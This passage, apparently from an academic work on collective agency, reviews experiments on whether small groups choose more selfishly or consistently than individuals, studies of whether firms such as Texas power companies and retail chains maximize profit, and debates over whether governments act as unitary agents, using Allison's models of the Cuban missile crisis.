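In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other side rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. Individuals instead offer about 40 percent on average and often reject offers below 30 percent. When Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv had groups of three play the game, the groups offered less. In a trust game, where one side can send money that is tripled and the other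 side decides how much to return, groups of three also sent less than individuals did.

Kugler and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why groups choose more selfishly than individuals. Members can encourage each other to be selfish, outsiders can't easily tell who was responsible for a group's choice, and groups may expect more greed from their opponents. One selfish member can also have a lot of influence. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, where each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, a single member who wanted to betray the other side got the whole group to do so more than half the time.

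A group can be more selfish than its members without being more consistent. Someone who gives away 40 percent of every sum chooses just as consistently as someone who gives away 1 percent. Game theorists often count both consistency and selfishness as part of "rationality", so a group can come closer to their prediction simply by being more selfish than its members. Groups can also differ from individuals in ways that have little to do with selfishness. In a series of laboratory experiments, Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2025) found that groups interfered less than individuals did with other people's choices.

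The pattern has exceptions. Groups were more likely than individuals to bid too much in some auctions, although they bid better in a simulated company takeover. In the dictator game, where one side alone decides how much to give the other, groups of two who talked face to face were more generous than individuals in one experiment, while groups of three who communicated by computer were less generous than individuals in another.

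### Better at problems with an answer

Groups have a clearer advantage at problems where a member can show the others the right answer. In the guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best choice would be about 33. If everyone chose 33, the best choice would be about 22, and so on down to zero. Martin Kocher, Matthias Sutter and Sabine Strauß found that groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups chose lower numbers in later rounds. The groups learned faster, which is a skill rather than a kind of consistency.

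*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) separates the effect of talking from the effect of voting. The researchers recruited 156 students in Rotterdam for 52 sessions of three people each. All the students first chose between lotteries on their own. In the second stage, 21 trios decided by majority, 18 had to agree unanimously, and the members of 13 control trios continued to choose alone. Finally, everyone chose alone again.

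Some of the choices had a right answer that was easy to miss. In one pair of lotteries, the outcome depended on a 20-sided die:

| Prize | Sides that pay it in lottery A | Sides that pay it in lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| €35 | 4 | 5 |
| €30 | 1 | 0 |
| €10 | 0 | 2 |
| €5 | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |

Lottery B is the same as lottery A, except that the €30 prize is raised to €35 and two of the €5 prizes are raised to €10, so anyone who wants more money should choose B. But a student who ignores how many sides pay each amount compares only €35, €30 and €5 with €35, €10 and €5, which makes A look better.

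| Share choosing the better lottery | Stage 1 (alone) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 (alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.6% | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Majority | 42.9% | 63.8% | 62.2% |
| Unanimity | 31.5% | 48.9% | 50.4% |

Baillon and colleagues also simulated majority votes from the students' first-stage answers to test voting without discussion. Among the students who later had to reach unanimity, the share of correct choices fell from 31.5 percent individually to 22.2 percent in the simulated votes, as we should expect when most voters are wrong. The researchers credit both voting and discussion with reducing errors, but these figures suggest that discussion accounted for most of the reduction.

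The groups' discussions also mattered. In nearly 40 percent of the groups, someone argued that one lottery was at least as good whichever side of the die came up. These groups improved a lot, and their members still did better when they chose alone afterwards. Groups in which nobody made the argument did no better than the control students. Part of this difference may reflect who was in the groups, because students in the majority groups where someone made the argument had already chosen somewhat better in the first stage.

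### How voting can create contradictions

The same students faced pairs of choices between lotteries where either option could be reasonable on its own, but some combinations of choices were inconsistent. Suppose you first choose between €9 for certain and an 80 percent chance of €12, and then between a 25 percent chance of €9 and a 20 percent chance of €12. The second choice divides both chances in the first by four. Expected utility theory values a lottery by averaging the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, so this change can't affect which option is better. Someone who takes the safer option in one choice should take it in the other. But many people choose the certain €9 in the first and the riskier €12 in the second, which economists call the common ratio effect.

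Baillon and colleagues show how voting can make this worse. Suppose 30 percent of people choose safe both times, 30 percent choose risky both times, and 40 percent choose safe and then risky. Three people drawn at random vote on each choice. The group chooses safe and then risky unless at least two of its members always choose safe (a 21.6 percent chance) or at least two always choose risky (also 21.6 percent). So 56.8 percent of groups are inconsistent, compared with 40 percent of individuals. For example, if one member always chooses safe, another always chooses risky, and the third switches, the third is on the winning side both times, so the group switches too. As with the insurer's directors who voted on p, q and r, the contradiction comes from taking the votes separately.

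Voting can also make groups more consistent than their members. Suppose 40 percent of people choose the safe option both times, 30 percent choose safe and then risky, and 30 percent choose risky and then safe. Then 60 percent of individuals are inconsistent, but 56.8 percent of randomly formed three-person groups that decide by majority vote will choose the safe option both times.

In the experiment, voting made choices less consistent. The share of inconsistent pairs, in which a safe choice was followed by a risky one, rose from 38.9 to 56.2 percent in the majority groups and from 45.0 to 58.9 percent in the unanimity groups, but hardly changed in the control group. Simulated votes without discussion produced about the same share as the real groups, so discussion didn't help. Most of the increase disappeared when the students chose alone again. In another set of paired choices, which tested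 expected utility theory in a different way, groups were about as inconsistent as individuals.

Two people can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and pairs choose about as consistently as individuals. In *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999) found that pairs showed the common ratio effect in a pattern very close to that of individuals. With one exception, they also found no sign that deciding in a pair made people more consistent afterwards. Couples who have lived together for years don't seem to do better. In *An experiment on risky choice amongst households*, Bateman and Munro had established couples choose between lotteries, both separately and together. Other researchers cite the results as evidence that couples violate expected utility theory as often as individuals. Munro's survey of such experiments, *Intra-household Experiments*,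 likewise concludes that households show much the same anomalies as individuals.

These tests cover only one requirement of consistency, and people may break others more badly. In an experiment that tested all the axioms of expected utility theory together, Quah (2025) reports that most people departed much less from the rule behind the common ratio effect than from more basic rules, such as having a single ranking of the options and never choosing a plainly worse lottery. Discussion did help Baillon and colleagues' students avoid plainly worse lotteries, which may matter more than the groups' failure on the common ratio test.

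### Groups on a budget

Budget experiments test whether all of a group's choices fit one ranking. In *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights* (2011), Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock gave 102 students €10 to divide among wine, orange juice and M&Ms at nine sets of prices. Each student did this both alone and with a friend or romantic partner. On their own, 92 percent made no contradictory choices. Random choices would have passed the test 18 percent of the time, so the researchers subtracted 18 from 92 and scored the individuals at 74 percent. The 51 pairs scored about 72 percent on the same measure.

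Since most of the individuals were perfectly consistent, the pairs had little room to do better. The students also had calculators, unlimited time and permission to change earlier answers, so they could remove contradictions as they worked. Still, nearly all the pairs had to combine two people's tastes, and this hardly reduced their consistency. Ringdal and Vermeulen (2021) used a similar method with 424 married couples in Nairobi, who divided money between themselves and nutritious meals for one of their children. They found strong support for individual rationality and cooperation between spouses.

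Adding an option can also reveal inconsistent choices. In a hiring experiment, Jerel Slaughter and colleagues added a third candidate who was clearly worse than one of the other two. This should not change which of those two is better, but it swayed groups even more than it swayed individuals. Groups may be more vulnerable because "better than the third candidate" is an easy reason to give other people.

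A larger budget experiment could show whether a group's size affects how consistently it chooses. Cai (2025), in *Collective Rationality*, registered a plan to recruit 320 people, who would make 25 budget choices alone and then 25 more in groups, half of the groups with three members and half with five. The researchers planned to score both sets of choices with the critical cost efficiency index and to finish by the end of 2025, but no results appear to have been published yet. Because everyone was to choose alone first, practice might explain a higher score in the groups. But each member was also to write down her own choice before the group discussed it, so the researchers could compare a group with its members in the same round, at the same prices.

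### Keeping to a plan

The strongest result in favor of groups concerns consistency over time. *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2013) describes an experiment in which 60 people in Rennes, France, attended three sessions four weeks apart. They stated how much money on an early date they valued as much as €100 on a later date. They also answered in 12 fixed groups of five, for which the later amount was €500, shared equally. Before each group decision, members announced their preferred answers anonymously in four straw polls. They then voted, and the median vote became the group's answer.

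A decision counted as patient if the person or group refused to give up any money to be paid sooner. Individuals made patient decisions 42.3 percent of the time, and groups 80.6 percent. To test whether people kept to their plans, the researchers compared answers about the same two dates from different sessions. Between the second and third sessions, individuals' answers shifted by about 3 percent on average, which was statistically significant, while groups' answers shifted by less than 1 percent, which was not. Surprisingly, the individuals became more patient as the dates approached, whereas the usual failure of willpower is to become less patient.

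This can be reconciled with Jackson and Yariv's theorem that groups whose members differ in patience will be time-inconsistent, because the theorem applies to groups that keep giving weight to those differences, and these groups mostly stopped doing so. During the straw polls, members moved toward asking for the full €500, and most groups then gave this answer every time. A group that values €500 in eight weeks as much as €500 in four has no reason to abandon a plan to wait.

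This consistency disadvantaged the impatient members. Among the people whose own choices were patient, 78 percent got their way in more than four of the six group decisions, while none of the impatient people did. In Millner and Heal's example, the partnership likewise kept to its plans but left its impatient partner worse off.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues also calculated what a planner would have decided by combining each group's individual answers without discussion. The planner's decisions were inconsistent over time in one of two comparisons. This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because many of the members were inconsistent on their own, which may explain the planner's inconsistency.

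The study also included only 12 groups, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest inconsistency. Most groups chose the highest sensible answer each time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a group would behave if it settled on a less obvious one, such as €460.

### From five students to a firm

Small groups bargain harder than individuals in most games and solve some problems better, but they aren't reliably more consistent. It is hard to say how far these findings apply to organizations, because Kugler and colleagues mostly reviewed experiments with "unitary groups", whose members have no conflicting interests in the payoffs. When a group of three wins €30, each member gets €10. In a firm, members' interests can conflict, as when an order earns the sales director a bonus but causes serious problems for the factory manager.

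Members of a laboratory group also usually see the whole problem and answer every question together. Much of the noise in an organization comes from different people answering similar questions separately, like the underwriters in Kahneman's audit. An experiment with a single group can't produce that kind of inconsistency. It also doesn't show what happens when bad news has to pass through several layers of managers who want promotions.

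These differences make the laboratory groups look more coherent than firms would be, but other differences make them look less coherent. Students in an experiment have no manual for pricing risks, no record of last year's decisions and no accountant to check their sums. They can't give a probability problem to an actuary or dismiss a colleague who keeps getting it wrong. A firm with these resources might avoid a contradiction that three bright students would miss. The experiments don't measure how large these advantages and disadvantages are, so we can't tell from them which are greater overall.

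The results can also change with small details of the setting. In an experiment that simulated hiring, groups offered lower wages than individuals when they communicated by computer, but not when they talked face to face. Because the way a small group communicates can change its choices, it would be rash to use these experiments to predict how an organization of thousands will behave.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited but somewhat useful. A study of mutual funds found no significant difference in performance between funds run by teams and funds run by one manager. In a betting pool on when the ice would break up in Alaska, groups' bets were closer to the actual date and varied less than individuals' bets. These groups dealt with real money and real uncertainty, but they were small and each made only one kind of decision.

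An experiment would tell us more about organizations if it gave members different jobs and pay, let some groups keep written records, and replaced members one at a time. Researchers could then test whether the fifth set of members still kept to the first set's plans.

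## Do firms act like single profit-maximizing agents?

Economists usually model a firm as a single agent that sets its prices and output to maximize profit. They often use this assumption to infer a firm's costs, which it keeps secret, from its prices. This method can't test the assumption, because any prices would maximize profit under some set of costs.

To test whether a firm maximizes profit, researchers need a market where they can measure costs separately, calculate the most profitable choice, and compare it with what the firm did. This test measures consistency with one goal, profit, whereas the budget experiments allow any consistent set of preferences. A firm also needs skill as well as coherence to do well on it.

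### An auction with a right answer

In 2001, Texas opened a wholesale market in which companies that own power plants sell electricity to the utilities that serve customers. The companies sell most of it under private contracts, and each day they tell the grid operator how much they plan to produce in each hour of the next day. When demand turns out higher or lower than planned, the operator uses an auction to adjust production. Each company submits an offer listing how much more or less it will produce at each price. The operator finds the price at which the offers meet demand, and every company trades at that price. In the market's early years, these auctions handled about 2 to 5 percent of the state's power.

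Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied early-evening electricity auctions from September 2001 to January 2003. They calculated what it cost each plant to produce a little more power, mainly from its fuel efficiency and the price of fuel. Because they had every company's bids, they could also work out how much any one company would have sold at each price.

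Suppose a company can produce extra power for $20 a megawatt-hour. At that price it would sell 300 megawatt-hours, and it loses 50 of them for each dollar it adds. A markup of m dollars earns

m × (300 − 50m),

which is highest when m is 3. The company then sells 150 megawatt-hours and earns $450. With a markup of $5, it would sell only 50 and earn $250.

Contracts complicate this. If p is the price, c the cost of the last megawatt-hour, q the amount the company sells, Q the amount it has already promised at a fixed price, and s the sales it loses when the price rises by a dollar, the best bid satisfies

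p − c = (q − Q) / s.

If the company in the example had already promised 100 megawatt-hours, it would gain from a higher market price only on the rest of its sales, and its best markup would fall to $2. The companies kept their contracts secret, so Hortaçsu and Puller inferred the contracted quantity, Q, from the point where a company's bids crossed its costs. This method assumes that a company bids above cost when it is a net seller and below cost when it is a net buyer, a much weaker assumption than that it maximizes profit.

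The company also has to bid before it knows how much power the grid will need. But a hot day changes the amount the company can sell by about the same quantity at every price. So the company can work out the best price and quantity for each level of demand and submit them all as one schedule.

### How close the companies came

Hortaçsu and Puller scored each company by the profit it added by bidding, as a share of the most it could have added. A company that stayed out of the auction and only settled its contracts at the market price would score zero. The last column of the table gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the company did perfectly on all its contract sales, which the researchers could not check.

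| Company | Most it could add per hour | Share it achieved | Upper limit for all its sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% | 98% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% | 97% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% | 80% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% | 77% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% | 91% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% | 85% |
| Denton Municipal Electric | $31 | 35% | 98% |

Reliant and TXU were the two largest companies. Twenty-two of the 35 companies scored below 20 percent, and two would have done better by not bidding. Companies with more to sell generally scored higher, by about 5 percentage points for every additional 100 megawatts. But this measure of size explained only 15 percent of the variation in scores, and the small city utility in Bryan did better than TXU.

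The low-scoring companies mostly erred by asking too high a price. In one auction, Guadalupe could produce more power for $28 a megawatt-hour but offered none until the price reached $33. It could also have saved $28 for each megawatt-hour it bought in the auction instead of producing, but it wouldn't buy until the price fell to $11. Companies outside the six best performers traded in 31 percent of auctions, although trading would have been profitable in 89 percent.

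These companies had enough information to do better. The grid operator published the combined bids after two days, so a company could assume that its rivals would bid as they had three days earlier and calculate its best reply. This would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, against $1,204 with perfect knowledge of the rivals' bids. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) tested the same rule on 99 auctions from the market's second year and found that it would have earned every company except the largest more than its actual bids did.

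They also found that each company made the same kind of mistake from one auction to the next. A company whose bids rose too steeply kept bidding too steeply. Such a company's bidding has little noise and may well be consistent over time, but it falls far short of maximizing profit.

### Firms with a poor picture of their rivals

A company can pursue profit and still bid badly if it misjudges its rivals. Hortaçsu and colleagues modeled this with a "cognitive hierarchy". A level-0 company doesn't think about its rivals and uses the auction only to meet its contracts. A level-1 company chooses its best bid assuming all its rivals are at level 0. A level-2 company assumes its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. A company at a low level expects its rivals to offer little power, so it overestimates how much it can charge.

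The researchers estimated the levels of 12 companies from their bids. The smallest had about a 50 percent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 percent chance of being at level 1, while the largest bid much as standard theory predicts. Companies whose trading managers had studied economics, business or finance also tended to be at higher levels, but this evidence is only suggestive because the researchers had to guess from LinkedIn and similar sources who had been in charge.

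A two-month outage at a nuclear plant then let the researchers see how the companies responded to new circumstances. With less nuclear power available, each company could raise its price with less risk of losing sales to rivals. The companies at higher levels adjusted their bids accordingly, and those at lower levels didn't. Even when estimated without data from the outage, the model predicted profits during the outage better than the assumption that every company bids optimally.

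Pettit's robot differed from an alarm clock because it could adapt to a change like this. By that standard, the largest Texas companies looked like agents in this market, and the smallest looked more like systems that follow a fixed rule. A small company might still count as an agent because of what it did elsewhere, such as negotiating contracts.

### Was it worth bidding well?

Hortaçsu and Puller thought the companies' low scores were mostly reasonable, because good bidding requires staff and software. One market participant told them that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, which a small company might sensibly decide not to spend.

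This defense works for Denton, which could have gained only about $270,000 a year even if every hour had been as profitable as the one the researchers studied. It does not work well for Guadalupe, which gave up about $2,240 an hour, or nearly $20 million a year on the same assumption. The hour studied was in the early evening, a busy time, so the true figure was probably lower, but a tenth of that $20 million would have covered the running costs of a trading desk. Hortaçsu and colleagues made a similar calculation for the companies in their study, found potential gains of $4.3 million to $37.4 million a year, and concluded that the cost of bidding was not the explanation.

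Several companies told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check afterwards how well they had bid, and that they found the researchers' analysis useful. A company that never calculates what it is losing can't tell whether a trading desk would be worth the cost. It would also learn slowly. The 2008 study found that scores rose by about 10 percentage points a year, but the 2019 study found no substantial learning, and companies offered about as much power in the second year as in the first.

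British companies may have done better with more time. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite Doraszelski and colleagues' finding that equilibrium theory could explain bidding in a British electricity market three to four years after deregulation. The Texas data end after about a year and a half, so they can't show whether the companies there eventually did as well.

The mistakes also affected the public. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated, from an incomplete set of auctions, that balancing supply and demand cost 27 percent more than it would have if every company had bid its true costs. They attributed about a fifth of the excess to six relatively skillful companies that used their market power, and the rest to companies that priced cheap plants out of the auction. Texas would have wasted less fuel if this second group had been better at pursuing profit.

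### One price for every store

A retail chain can reduce its profit by making its stores more alike. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, showed that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and competition vary widely between stores. They estimated how strongly each store's customers respond to prices, and calculated that the median chain earns $16 million less a year than it would with profit-maximizing prices.

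Suppose a chain has two stores and sells a product that costs it $2. At a price of p dollars, the store in a poor neighborhood sells 100 × (6 − p) units a week and the store in a rich one sells 100 × (10 − p).

| | Poor neighborhood | Rich neighborhood | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best price for each store | $4 | $6 | $2,000 |
| Profit at those prices | $400 | $1,600 | |
| Best single price | $5 | $5 | $1,800 |
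| Profit at that price | $300 | $1,500 | |

The single price costs the chain a tenth of its profit and makes poor customers pay a dollar more and rich ones a dollar less. An earlier version of the research, Della Vigna and Gentzkow (2017), also concluded that uniform pricing significantly raises the prices poorer households pay relative to richer ones.

Differences in average prices between chains are broadly what profit maximization would predict, given each chain's customers. A chain in wealthy areas, for example, can set high prices everywhere. Head offices apparently set prices to suit their typical store and adjust them little for stores that differ from it.

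The 2017 version considered advertising, tacit collusion, fairness concerns, and the fixed costs of managing many prices, and found the most support for fixed costs. The published version put more weight on managerial inertia and on worries about brand image, which people in the industry often mentioned. Fixed costs alone would justify the median chain's policy only if setting better prices cost it more than $16 million a year.

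Uniform prices may also soften competition. A chain that charges one price nationwide can't undercut a local rival without cutting its price everywhere, so it has less reason to start a local price war. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports on a Columbia Business School study of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which concluded that a national price can be more profitable than local ones, depending on the competition a retailer faces. A calculation that takes rivals' prices as given would miss this advantage and overstate the loss from uniform pricing. But cameras are expensive and easy to compare, so the result may not hold for supermarket goods such as canned soup.

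### One rate for every division

Companies can make a similar mistake when they choose investments. To compare future payments with a payment today, a company discounts them at a rate that should be higher for riskier projects. A project that pays $1 a year forever is worth $1/0.10 = $10 at a rate of 10 percent and $1/0.08 = $12.50 at 8 percent. If 10 percent is the right rate for the project's risk, a company that uses 8 percent will overvalue the project by 25 percent.

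Surveys show that most firms use a single discount rate for all their projects. Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, tested whether this changes how firms invest. (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital, the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require.) From 1987 to 2007, their sample included about 750 American companies a year with divisions in more than one industry. They measured an industry's risk by how strongly its share prices moved with the whole stock market, after adjusting for debt.

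A single rate favors riskier projects, and Krüger and colleagues found that the riskier a secondary division was compared with the main one, the more these companies invested in it, even after adjusting for differences in growth opportunities. These companies seem to use the same hurdle when they should use different ones, which is the opposite of the mistake the managers made in the earlier example of the paint and plastics divisions.

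The estimate of the cost comes from acquisitions, where the reaction of the buyer's share price can be measured. A buyer in a safe industry that applies its own low discount rate to a riskier business will tend to overpay. When such deals were announced, the buyer's shares did worse by about 0.8 percent of the buyer's value, an average of $16 million a deal. This is investors' first estimate of the loss, and it doesn't include what companies lose when they misjudge their own divisions.

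Krüger and colleagues attribute the mistake to bounded rationality: managers use simple rules because careful analysis takes effort. The pattern was weaker when a secondary division was large, when a company's divisions differed more in risk, and when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares. It also weakened over time, perhaps because more finance directors had learned modern methods. A single rate may also have political advantages, because if each division had its own, every manager would have a reason to argue that her division was safer than it looked.

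### When is a loss really a mistake?

Some of these firms may have wanted something other than current profit. Any of them could reasonably accept a loss now to protect its reputation or avoid a risk. Cyert and March's firm tries only to meet several goals well enough, so it wouldn't look for the most profitable choice.

Such explanations can be tested when they predict something besides the loss. Hortaçsu and Puller could rule out risk aversion because the best schedule earns the most at every level of demand, so a cautious company would choose it too. Collusion was implausible because the big companies would have had to pay many small ones to stay out of the auction. The low scores also did not come mainly from utilities with public goals. City-owned utilities did about as well as investor-owned ones, and independent power producers that had never been regulated utilities did worst. However,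 none of these differences was clear once the researchers adjusted for size.

The image explanation for uniform prices could be tested in a similar way. If chains fear that customers will resent paying more than people elsewhere, prices should vary more between stores whose customers rarely see each other's prices. Fear of complaints about unfairness would explain why a chain charges the same in Maine and Arizona only if customers could compare prices, for example through online price lists.

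The defense becomes untestable when the only evidence for the other goal is the choice it is meant to explain. Someone could say that Guadalupe must have valued a quiet life at $2,240 an hour, since that is what it gave up. The same reasoning would explain any bid, just as economists can find costs to fit any prices. No conduct could then count against the claim that firms act as coherent agents.

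### Teaching firms to run better

If firms lose money because they lack good procedures, giving them better ones should help. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in 2013, at 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. A management consultancy spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. At 14 randomly chosen plants, it then spent four months helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn. The other six plants received only the diagnosis.

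Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the control plants, as quality improved and the plants held less stock. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants. Because the trial assigned the extra help at random, it is much better evidence that procedures cause performance than the link between size and bidding in Texas. But it covered only a small number of firms, all in one industry.

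The trial measured performance, not coherence, and the researchers didn't test whether the firms' choices fit together better afterwards.

The results are some evidence against the defense that firms are pursuing other goals. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of a practice, and others didn't believe it would pay. A firm that had knowingly given up profit for something it valued more would have had less reason to change after free advice.

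When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. The most common reasons for dropping a practice included the manager leaving the plant and the directors having too little time. Some practices lasted only while a particular manager stayed, unlike the routines Nelson and Winter described, which outlast the people who devised them.

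## Do governments act like single agents?

News reports often describe "Washington" or "Moscow" as wanting something. Political scientists do much the same when they treat a state as a unitary actor and explain its conduct as if one person had chosen it. They can't test this assumption the way economists tested the Texas power companies, because a state has no equivalent of profit that outsiders can calculate. Most have instead studied how governments reached particular decisions, to see whether those decisions fit one set of goals.

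### Three accounts of one crisis

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Allison (1968) pointed out in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that most analysts explain such events by looking for a goal that would make each nation's action reasonable. He compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Viewers would assume that each side had one player with a plan, but a side's pieces might belong to several organizations that each follow a fixed routine, or to several players who bargain over every move. Allison developed these three possibilities in a 1971 book, which he revised with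 Philip Zelikow in 1999. The table applies them to the two main decisions of the crisis.

| The state as | Why were there missiles in Cuba, in plain view? | Why did the United States choose a blockade? |
|---|---|---|
| A rational actor | The Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and Cuba was a cheap place from which to threaten it | A blockade showed resolve but left Khrushchev to decide whether to start a fight |
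| Organizations following procedures | Construction crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had no need to hide them | The Air Force's existing plans called for a much larger attack than the limited strike that civilians had in mind |
| Officials bargaining | Soviet leaders with different worries, such as Cuba, Berlin and the military budget, could all support the plan | Advisers who opposed an air strike joined forces and won the president over |

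The procedural account seems most convincing for actions that are hard to explain as rational choices. A state that wanted to surprise its enemy should have hidden the launch sites, so the lack of camouflage looks like the work of crews following a manual.

### What the archives changed

Allison wrote the first edition without access to Soviet files or to the recordings that Kennedy secretly made of his meetings. Both have since become available, and they weaken several of his explanations.

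The Soviet plan to put missiles in Cuba came largely from one man, Nikita Khrushchev. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for a 1997 history, found that he proposed it in May 1962 and that his colleagues approved it unanimously, although Anastas Mikoyan had objected at first. They also found that Khrushchev cared more about defending Cuba than Allison had supposed.

In 2023, Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok reported a different cause for the missing camouflage, based on newly released Soviet military files. The planners had expected palm trees to hide the missiles, but the trees were too sparse, and a Soviet general stationed in Cuba had warned that the Americans would see the sites from the air. This is still a failure of organization, but it looks less like the result of a routine than of ambitious managers keeping bad news from their superiors.

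Allison's book used the story of obsolete American missiles in Turkey to show how little presidents control. Kennedy had supposedly ordered their removal long before the Cuban missile crisis, and was angry to learn that they were still there. The historian Barton Bernstein and others later found no such order, only a request in August 1962 for advice on how to remove them.

The recordings show Kennedy leaning toward an air strike on the first day and then changing his mind. On October 27 he was more willing than most of his advisers to give up the missiles in Turkey in exchange for those in Cuba. He then made that deal in secret, telling only a few advisers.

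Both governments therefore acted largely as one person decided at the top, but they were much less unified lower down. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Kennedy reportedly said of the second incident that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

The Cuban missile crisis is a poor basis for generalizing about governments. Allison chose it partly because the rational account should work best when a small group decides under an extreme threat. Presidents usually spend much less time on routine issues such as farm subsidies.

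### Faults in the models

The models also have logical problems that more archival evidence could not fix. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argued that Allison's rational actor was too simple for a fair test of the rational actor model. It seems to have one goal, chooses once, and faces no uncertainty. A real state can want both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect an ally, and it can still be rational if it weighs the two consistently. Allison rejected the defense of Cuba as the main Soviet motive because other actions would have defended Cuba better, but an action that serves several goals need not be the best way to achieve any one of them.

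The rational actor also barely considers what its opponent will do. Bendor and Hammond describe a game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to send missiles and the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba. Suppose the Soviet Union gains 2 if it sends missiles unnoticed, loses 2 if the United States catches it, and gets 0 if it sends none. Inspection costs the United States 1 and always finds any missiles, while missiles that it fails to notice cost it 4. If the United States always inspected, the Soviet Union would never send missiles, so inspection would be a waste. If the United States never inspected, the Soviet Union would always send them. In equilibrium, each side has to keep the other guessing. The United States inspects half the time, which makes the Soviet Union's expected gain from sending missiles

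½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0,

the same as from holding back. The Soviet Union sends missiles a quarter of the time, so that the expected cost of not inspecting, ¼ × 4, equals the cost of inspecting.

A perfectly coherent state might inspect in one month and not in the next, with nothing else changed, because inspecting unpredictably can be the best strategy. An outsider who saw the United States do this might wrongly conclude that its agencies were at odds. A researcher who wants to measure a state's coherence from its conduct therefore has to know what strategic situation the state faces.

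Allison's second model assumes that simple procedures produce simple, predictable behavior. Bendor and Hammond show that they often don't. For example, suppose an agency sets each year's budget from last year's by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = 3.7 × xₜ × (1 − xₜ),

where x is the budget as a share of some maximum. Starting from 0.4, the budget goes to 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44 and 0.91, and it never settles down. Someone who saw only the figures might think that a different faction won every year, although the agency has followed one rule throughout.

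Bendor and Hammond also dispute Allison's view that limits on individual reasoning carry over to organizations. They argue that an organization can work on many parts of a problem at once, employ specialists, and assign the same task to several teams. The US Navy gave several teams the same task when it developed the Polaris missile. If three teams each have an even chance of finishing a component on time and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

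They trace Allison's gloomier view to his baseline. He compared organizations with a perfectly rational actor, which made them look clumsy. Simon, whose work Allison drew on, compared them with real people, who could never have run a blockade alone. Routines can make an organization respond badly to an unusual event, but without them Kennedy would have had no photographs to discuss and no fleet ready to sail.

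The bargaining model fares worst. Bendor and Hammond ask why a president should bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. He may have to if they have allies in Congress or know things he doesn't, but the model does little to specify when he must. Bendor and Hammond find no evidence in Allison's own account that the blockade was a compromise, since it was the option Kennedy and his closest associates preferred. Advisers who argue may also share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, in which case they are doing what a careful person does when considering both sides of a question.

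The 1999 edition used the new evidence, but Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the book did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

### Is the state a person?

Some theorists argue that treating the state as a single actor is more than a convenient simplification. In *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004), Alexander Wendt observed that scholars of international relations agree on almost nothing except that it makes sense to attribute beliefs, interests and identities to states. He argued that states really do have intentions that can't be reduced to those of individuals, a position close to List and Pettit's. He went further than they did by asking whether a state might also be an organism or even be conscious, though he was much more tentative about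 consciousness.

One published reply, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), doubts that any state has ever been the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. The factual doubt matters more here. If agency comes in degrees, a state can fall short of the ideal and still be an agent, as a forgetful person is. But we would then need a way to measure how far short it falls, which Wendt's argument does not provide.

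A more cautious defense is that explanations which treat a state as a person are useful if they predict correctly, whatever states really are. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism* questions this defense. Successful prediction is indeed weak evidence when one leader dominates, as it was for the company whose sole owner makes every decision.

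### A test of rational decisions

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato offered a more definite test in *How States Think* (2023). They call a state's decision rational if it is based on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation among the people responsible. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, a coherent logic and some evidence behind it. They argue that most states meet this test most of the time. In a review of the book, Roberts (2023) thought many historians would readily accept that view.

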